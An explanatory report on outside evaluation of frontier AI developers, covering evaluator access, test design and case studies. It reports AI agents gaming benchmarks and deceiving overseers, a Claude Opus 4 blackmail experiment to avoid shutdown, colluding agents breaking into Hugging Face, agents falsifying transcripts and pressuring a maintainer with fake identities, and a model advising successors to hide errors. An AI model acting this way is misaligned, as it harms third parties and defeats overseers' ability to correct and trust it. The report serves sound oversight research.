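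When a model fails a task, its written reasoning, or chain of thought, may show whether it tried and got lost, refused, or failed on purpose. It can also clear a model of deception by showing that a false statement was a mistake. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes work with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of the model o3. When they removed passages in which the model suspected a test, its rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access cannot edit a model's reasoning, and would have had only the lower figure of 13.2% to report.

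An evaluator who reads only the chain of thought will miss anything the model does not write down. Anthropic searched the activations of Claude Mythos Preview for signs that the model recognised tests, and found them at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% in the written reasoning. Tools for reading activations can make errors, so the 6.5% is an estimate, but an evaluator limited to the written reasoning would have missed most of the suspected cases. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Outsiders could not have run either experiment without access to the model's internals. Apollo Research therefore asks that outside evaluators get the equivalent of any access a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they do not need it.

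An evaluator who can see the developer's own results has a better idea of where to look. Without them, the evaluator may spend a short visit repeating tests the company has already run, and miss the same gap the company missed. For one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Asking for such an assurance would reveal a direct conflict, but not whether OpenAI had tested hard enough. With full reports and transcripts, an evaluator could tell whether a model did badly because of its own limits or because the test was weak.

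Incident records show what a model did in actual use, including in situations that no one thought to test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's proposed approach to investigating incidents, which includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Such an investigation can show whether a worrying episode was isolated or part of a wider problem. Talking to staff also helps evaluators avoid mistaking a fault in their own set-up for a weakness in the model. Fine-tuning, for example, depends on settings that the developer's engineers may have spent weeks or months getting right.

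Some false positives come from cheating. NIST describes how Scale AI, another outside evaluator, caught models searching the internet for the answers to benchmark questions. Evaluators who saw only the scores would have credited those models with an ability they had not shown. A full record of each run lets evaluators find the cheating and correct for it.

More access would not fix a badly designed experiment. In a July 2025 report, AISI criticised tests for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI argued that many such tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated conclusions. Anthropic had recently published an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The coverage seldom mentioned that the researchers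 had been trying to produce blackmail and had kept closing off the model's other options. The experiment was useful evidence that the model could resort to blackmail under those conditions, but it did not show how often the model would do so in ordinary use. To find that out, evaluators need control conditions and realistic situations more than they need the model's weights.

### How many runs are enough?

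The time an evaluator has limits how many times it can run a test, and a small number of runs can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a dangerous behaviour appears in 2% of runs. Each run then has a 98% chance of showing nothing, and the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a model shows a behaviour in about 2% of runs, an evaluator with time for only 20 runs would miss it two times out of three. With 200 runs, the evaluator would have a 98% chance of seeing it at least once.

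Detecting rarer behaviour takes far more runs. If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator who does 200 runs has only about a 2% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance. The same behaviour would occur about a hundred times if a developer's agents carried out a million tasks.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, which they often are not. If the behaviour appears every time in 2% of situations and never in the rest, 200 runs of a single randomly chosen situation have only a 2% chance of finding it. The evaluator has to vary the situations, which takes more preparation than repeating one. The calculation also fails if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, because the behaviour would then be rarer in testing than in use.

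Long tasks make large samples slow to collect. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours, so 200 runs of that length, ten at a time, would take almost 13 days. Evaluators may not be able to run ten at a time. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), researchers often had to share a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Some had only days to study a model instead of the weeks they once had.

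Deeper access can save some of this time. If the dangerous answer is a single word, log-probabilities can show that it has a 2% chance of appearing, so the evaluator does not have to keep sampling until it does. Log-probabilities help less with an agent whose dangerous behaviour develops over hundreds of steps. Deeper access also cannot make up for a very short evaluation, because the evaluator would have no time to read the extra information. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually could not design new tests, build suitable scaffolds or rerun failed tests.

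Besides causing delay, a longer evaluation gives the developer more time to change the model, so the version the evaluator tests during those 20 business days may differ from the one the public gets.

### Why evaluators ask for access during training

Even a thorough test just before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes during internal use. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's production guardrails would have identified the incident as unsafe. If so, an outsider testing the public product would have tested it with safeguards that were not in place during the break-in.

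The same problem applies to internal deployment generally. Inside a company, a model may run without refusals, have access to source code and be monitored differently. Apollo Research warns that a misaligned model could start running copies of itself without authorisation or tamper with the training of its successor. Neither would require a public release. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn wrote on X, as Axios reported.

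Tests of released models still matter, because a release gives the model to people who may misuse it, but these tests are not enough on their own. UK AISI has suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for example when a model in training outperforms the best existing model on general benchmarks, and again after significant updates.

Training may also hide evidence that was visible earlier. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model would escape detection in its final form only if it was good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody could follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint might have been worse at choosing when to misbehave, or its reasoning might have been easier to follow. A worrying tendency could therefore appear halfway through training and no longer be visible by the end, either because training had removed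 it or the model had learned to conceal it. An evaluator with access only to the final model could not tell which had happened.

Apollo wants outsiders to test checkpoints, inspect the training data, and review the decisions the developer made when something went wrong. Checkpoints and training data could show when a tendency appeared and whether training had rewarded it. Reviewing decisions addresses a less obvious problem. Suppose engineers notice alarming reasoning in a checkpoint and respond by training the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after many rounds the engineers may have selected a model whose reasoning looks acceptable without making it any safer. Outsiders couldn't tell from the final model how many rounds there had been, so they would need the developer's records.

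Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to detect during training. When it published the proposal in July 2026, it also said that no scheming model had yet emerged outside experiments, so nobody could know which tests would work. It intends to carry out these assessments itself, which gives it an interest in the answer. Still, part of the case holds even if Apollo is wrong about scheming. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make:

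- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
- Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

An outsider with only the finished model can test the second claim and part of the fourth. The outsider needs the company's records to check whether training rewarded subversion, or whether the model attempted subversion inside the company.

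### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons not to give evaluators everything they ask for. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without safeguards, and the developer could not get the copy back. Partial access can also leak secrets. According to Charnock and colleagues, log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and activations and gradients may be enough to recover some of the weights.

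Giving evaluators access can also be dangerous. A transcript of biological testing may contain details about particular pathogens, and a report on a filter's weaknesses could help an attacker get past it. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that does not refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Incident records may contain customers' private conversations, which the developer has a duty to protect.

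Evaluators often work with several rival companies, and might carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. In October 2026 Reuters reported that AI companies worried that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. Under its pilot agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

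Evaluators can also make dangerous mistakes. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test by the security company Irregular in which OpenAI's model could reach the public internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The name of a fictional target matched a real web address, and the model attacked the real site. Irregular later traced several customers' incidents to the same fault. Before giving evaluators more dangerous versions of models, developers can reasonably ask for proof that the evaluators' test environments are secure.

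Giving evaluators access takes up a company's staff time. Engineers have to set up secure systems, answer questions and supervise visitors, often just before a release. Outsiders also need time to learn what the staff already know. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that outside evaluators can bring independence and special expertise, but says their work should complement the company's internal safety processes rather than replace them.

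The concern about stolen weights has the best answer, because evaluators can do most white-box work without having a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues propose an interface that runs an evaluator's tests on the developer's own servers. Evaluators could develop their tests on a mock version of the model, then send them to the developer to run on the real one. Nobody has fully solved how to design this interface, since an evaluator could still reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal data. But developers already accept some of these risks for commercial reasons, as OpenAI did when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5.

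More sensitive work can take place in secure rooms at the company. METR and Redwood's trial at OpenAI, which used escorts and company devices, showed that such visits are possible, at least for two people over three weeks. Casper and colleagues cite a larger example from the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities. Developers can also issue accounts that expire automatically, log every file a visitor opens, and limit each evaluator's access to what the job requires.

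Trade secrets are harder to protect. Apollo Research distinguishes between diffuse secrets, which are valuable only in bulk, and concentrated ones, which a person could pass on in a few sentences. The secrets in training data are mostly diffuse, so a developer can let evaluators study the data on company machines and limit how much they can copy. Apollo also suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Either would limit the damage from a leak while evaluators learned how to do the work.

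The developer could also run the evaluator's tests itself and return the results. That protects the developer but exposes the evaluator's tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) notes that evaluators have secrets to protect too, such as test questions that no model should see in advance. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them, deliberately or by accident, and the test would lose its value.

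The demand on staff time is easier to reduce. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard procedures and a dedicated member of staff to coordinate each evaluation. Apollo adds that outsiders can study a training run while it is in progress, so this work need not delay a release. But Apollo doubts that its findings would save developers much money, because companies already look hard for faults that make a product worse, so the staff time would mainly benefit the public.

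The best reason to limit evaluators' access is still that they could memorize a valuable secret, such as an algorithm, even in a secure room. Casper and colleagues reply that developers already run this risk whenever a rival hires one of their researchers. But each additional visitor adds to the risk, and they concede that a company may have less hold over outsiders than over its own employees. Companies usually protect themselves with a non-disclosure agreement, which can protect a training method but, if written too broadly, can also stop an evaluator from warning anyone about a danger.

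## What have outside evaluators found, and what did developers do about it?

In early 2026, four rival companies let METR examine how they used their most capable models internally. Since then, evaluators have investigated a break-in by AI agents, reviewed developers' risk reports, and estimated how much AI speeds up one company's research. Some of their tests have also gone wrong and led AI agents to attack real organisations.

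### AI agents inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its best internal models, including their raw chain of thought. The companies also shared confidential information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential information could be made public. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before METR published it in May, but they had no right to approve it.

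METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. On means, it found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth, according to METR's *Progress Report*. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use particular software and then added code to erase the evidence. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, it found that the companies' monitoring varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful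 behaviour.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected the second part of this conclusion to become much less certain within months.

This is an expert judgement about what agents could have done, and METR did not claim that any company had a rogue deployment. The terms of the pilot also limit what readers can learn from it. Any company could withdraw without public disclosure, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. That standard would be reasonable if METR had also applied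 it to flattering claims, but METR said it left the claims out partly because it needs good working relationships with the companies.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its second exercise, which ran from August to October, covered only Anthropic and addressed a different question.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a large group of agents at OpenAI acted together without permission, though inside tests that OpenAI had launched. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed how the agents came to attack Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them as a contractor. OpenAI first invited the three investigators for two days, then asked them back twice, for a total of six days on site. They used about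 $400,000 worth of free access to AI models.

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way, because the weakness they had to exploit did not give them what they needed, so they looked for ways to cheat.

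The investigators concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. Early accounts, such as the one in The Decoder, had said that they did it to steal the benchmark's solutions. But the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Hiding the solutions more carefully would therefore not have removed the reason for the attack.

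OpenAI had received a warning on 4 July, when heavy activity by agents caused an outage in the internal system that later hosted the message board. OpenAI investigated, worked to fix the vulnerability it found, and approved a restart of the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were communicating again. The investigators did not judge whether OpenAI should have restarted the tests, because OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside their scope.

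The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 a day, so they handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. These agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets, and described at least one malicious act too charitably. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

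Some of the evidence was missing or unreliable. The investigators estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators could not rule out more serious tampering. They also did not examine the period from 13 to 19 July, when OpenAI says agents compromised its own infrastructure.

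Mother Jones fairly called the result "not exactly a complete study", and the investigators had said much the same. The number of messages is more reliable than the account of the agents' motives, because it comes from the agents' own message board, while the account depended heavily on AI summaries.

OpenAI helped the investigation in some ways and limited it in others. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them a more complete set, which they believed greatly strengthened their report. But OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than a hundred. It also redacted some details of how it had trained the main model involved. Those details could matter because one researcher said OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they cooperated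 so readily here.

The investigators also worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They acknowledged that this worry influenced their decisions about drafting and redactions, but stood by their conclusions.

### Harm caused by the tests themselves

Evaluators have had similar accidents in their own tests. In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated networks by setting seven models to attack them, with internet access and with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 such actions:

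| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to pressure one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

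The runs were not independent, so the table may exaggerate how much more dangerous Mythos 5 is than the other models. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent. The rate of 9 runs in 43 is therefore a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way, even under the same conditions.

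AISI's own choices contributed to the incident. It had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's limits. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake cannot be the whole explanation. AISI could not say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

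AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' actions had begun three days earlier. AISI had no system for watching this test as it ran, so it relied on general security monitoring, which eventually picked up unusual data transfers. When it reported the incident, AISI was still working on live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and it planned an independent review by METR.

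Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the developers' new models were. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with AISI's account, because AISI is a government body that sells no models and it put much of the blame on its own test design.

Models also breached real companies during misconfigured tests that involved Irregular, a security company. In the Irregular test that SC Media described, the model should have had no internet access, whereas AISI had given its agents access on purpose. Because Irregular worked for several customers, the same fault led to incidents at more than one of them. Developers often have to use the same evaluator because there are only a few specialists, so one evaluator's mistakes can affect several developers.

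These incidents do not show that testing inside a company is safer, since the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own tests.

### Reviews of developers' risk reports

METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's written arguments, which is much less dangerous than running its models. In March 2026 it published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the unredacted report and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but suggested some further analysis.

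METR's next review was much more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

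METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports, in the months since the release, that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. The lack of reports is some evidence, because many people were using the model and some would probably have noticed. It would be much weaker evidence about a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

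SecureBio did a pilot review of one chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 report, and METR reviewed two other sections on very different terms. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could judge whether the argument was sound, but had no separate evidence for checking the facts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

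METR had far more information for the section on automated research, because it saw a private version of the report and extensive internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold at the time. METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

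### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR based that criticism on its second major exercise, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave it data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

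The most precise estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 this score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about this figure. If the 80% is a share of the extra speed, Anthropic's progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

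Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, those using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and making one person faster does not speed up the whole company as much. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

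The exercise also showed why access to unreleased models matters. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only the public models, one could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump.

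METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real research. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the exercise and had little confidence in this finding.

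Readers cannot check most of this for themselves, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on redacted material. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued, however, that revealing what drove the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the danger.

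That argument is serious, though it also protects Anthropic's commercial interests. It applies best to details of methods and less clearly to evidence about the size of the speed-up, but METR noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

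### Did the findings change any decisions?

In May 2025, after testing an early version of Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, either internally or externally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, a document that describes a model's testing and risks. Anthropic said the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions and that it had largely fixed this problem. It released a later version that month.

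The public never got the version that Apollo objected to, which is consistent with Apollo's advice. But Anthropic said its own tests of early versions had found similar behaviour, so it might have made the same corrections anyway. The main effect of Apollo's warning was probably to inform the public, which learned that an outsider had objected and could compare the objection with the company's reply.

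In May 2026, METR issued a critical review of a published Anthropic risk report, which led Anthropic to plan revisions to the report's evidence and how it presented that evidence. METR then issued a second version of its review that took account of the revisions it expected. The report's conclusion that the risk was very low did not change, and METR had not asked Anthropic to change it.

The review also came three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, too late to affect the release. METR's judgement that the mid-July models might have crossed a warning threshold appeared in November, almost four months later. Reviews this slow can improve a company's next report, but they cannot stop the company from using or releasing the model under review.

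The November findings put more direct pressure on Anthropic, because its own safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In its August report, Anthropic had said that AI made the company's research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In early November, the company said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works for METR but was giving a personal opinion, and she had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted report.

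The disagreement depends partly on the baseline. As Cotra describes the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR measured progress against the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had sustained a faster rate earlier, doubling METR's baseline would not be enough to meet the threshold. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also includes values both below and above two. Anthropic's "may imminently meet" and Cotra's reading are therefore both defensible, and the evidence that might help decide between them is largely redacted.

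McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stood against its policy, along with new steps to strengthen safety and security. He did not announce a slowdown, although during METR's assessment Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the whole industry to slow down.

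Findings can also reach people with power over developers. On 30 September Chris Painter, by then METR's president, testified before a US Senate subcommittee about the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. In his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he stressed that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had actually done. METR has also urged companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

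None of these cases shows what a developer would do if an evaluator called a finished model too dangerous to release. Apollo objected to an early version, and METR agreed each time that the models in the automated-research reports posed a low catastrophic risk. Anthropic could accept much of the criticism without withdrawing a product.

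## On what terms do Anthropic and OpenAI now let evaluators inside?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this the first step in his plan to slow the industry down. He said evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts, and critics have since judged OpenAI by that phrase.

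The phrase leaves a lot open, because employees at the same company don't all have the same access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) interpreted it as a promise of access to training, evaluation and deployment. METR was more specific in an October proposal quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It said evaluators would ideally have the same code and infrastructure as "an employee studying similar questions", including the training code. Reuters reported that METR also asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

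OpenAI had meanwhile set out narrower terms in its principles for outside assessors, published on 22 September and summarised by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The principles are built around safety claims, which are specific statements about a model that evidence can test, and safety cases, which combine those claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception or cheating. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication.

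An inspection organised this way can be rigorous, but the evaluator has less freedom than an employee. An employee who comes across a problem can often follow it up, even if the company has made no claim about it, while an evaluator with an agreed scope may have to negotiate first. In its principles, OpenAI also called for both sides to settle scope and access before testing began, so its November agreements are closer to those principles than to Altman's promise.

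The table compares METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, and the four that OpenAI announced on 16 November.

| Agreement | Team and time | What the evaluator examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and company practices | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams see them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI could tell | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records |
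| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts |
| METR at OpenAI | – | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Checkpoints, recorded runs and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Training runs, by analysing models' internals | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, in Goodfire's words |

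### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic gave METR's six staff company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. It is developing three tiers of access, which Reuters described:

- **First tier:** evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact material, but they can challenge its redactions in public.
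- **Third tier:** evaluators have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier. METR is here.

Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The exclusion of customer data is the easiest to defend, because the data can include private conversations. Legal privilege mainly protects communications between a company and its lawyers, so it could hide part of what happened in an incident if lawyers lead the inquiry.

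The architecture is a harder case because a visitor could memorise it, but it can also matter for safety. For example, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk partly on the basis of an assumption about the model's design. METR's staff at Anthropic cannot check that kind of assumption themselves.

SecureBio is in the first tier, so it needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Reuters reported that Anthropic's reason for starting this way is that new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate and to build a working relationship. That is a good reason to let Anthropic comment on a draft, since it could catch misunderstandings, but a weaker reason to give it a veto, which it could also use against a review with no mistakes.

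METR's review of one section of Anthropic's August report was also subject to a veto, which Anthropic did not use. That is mildly reassuring, but an unused veto can still affect what a reviewer writes.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on model evaluations and adversarial testing, and was in talks with others, including Hugging Face. It described these partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR has.

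Security professionals disagreed about how much METR's team could accomplish. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. He added that employee-level access brings an employee's volume of documents, so six people who also have to design their own tests would spend most of their time keeping up and would leave some things unread. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, however, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped that other developers would copy it.

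Krell is right that METR cannot certify the whole company. Assessing a single question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, took 11 weeks. But six people can find a lot if they choose where to look, especially if the company does not know in advance what they will open. The small staff becomes a serious problem if readers assume that METR has checked everything it does not mention. Adding evaluators would help with the workload, but those in the lower tiers could not take over METR's work that requires employee-like access.

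### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* divided the work among four organisations. Each receives "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in ITPro), depending on what its assessment needs. OpenAI listed source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff among these resources, but no evaluator automatically gets all of them.

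**Apollo Research** will study whether models try to subvert their own alignment and controls, or those of their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions, on training, testing, internal use and detection. These match the claims Apollo had earlier wanted developers to prove.

OpenAI has already seen some basis for the concern about successors. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News. Apollo and OpenAI had also found that over the course of reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a model's attempts and not others, models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to reward over what users had asked for. A model trained this way might learn to look well behaved to whatever is grading it.

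Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining three questions. For the training report, it can query checkpoints and examine the results of training runs, including the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. It will also see records of how OpenAI intervened in training. This is much of what Apollo asked for in July.

OpenAI has limited this access to agreed claims and to particular models and periods. If a model outside that selection tried to sabotage its successor, Apollo might never see the evidence. OpenAI can withhold material for security, commercial or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

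**Transluce** will assess OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how it is scored. This is useful because a company can pass all its own tests if they are poor. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff start in early December and will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and can run some of their own tests.

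Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

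The biggest restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. It may therefore find a serious problem in a model that OpenAI's staff already use and be unable to tell the public. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside management will know, but OpenAI will decide how to respond.

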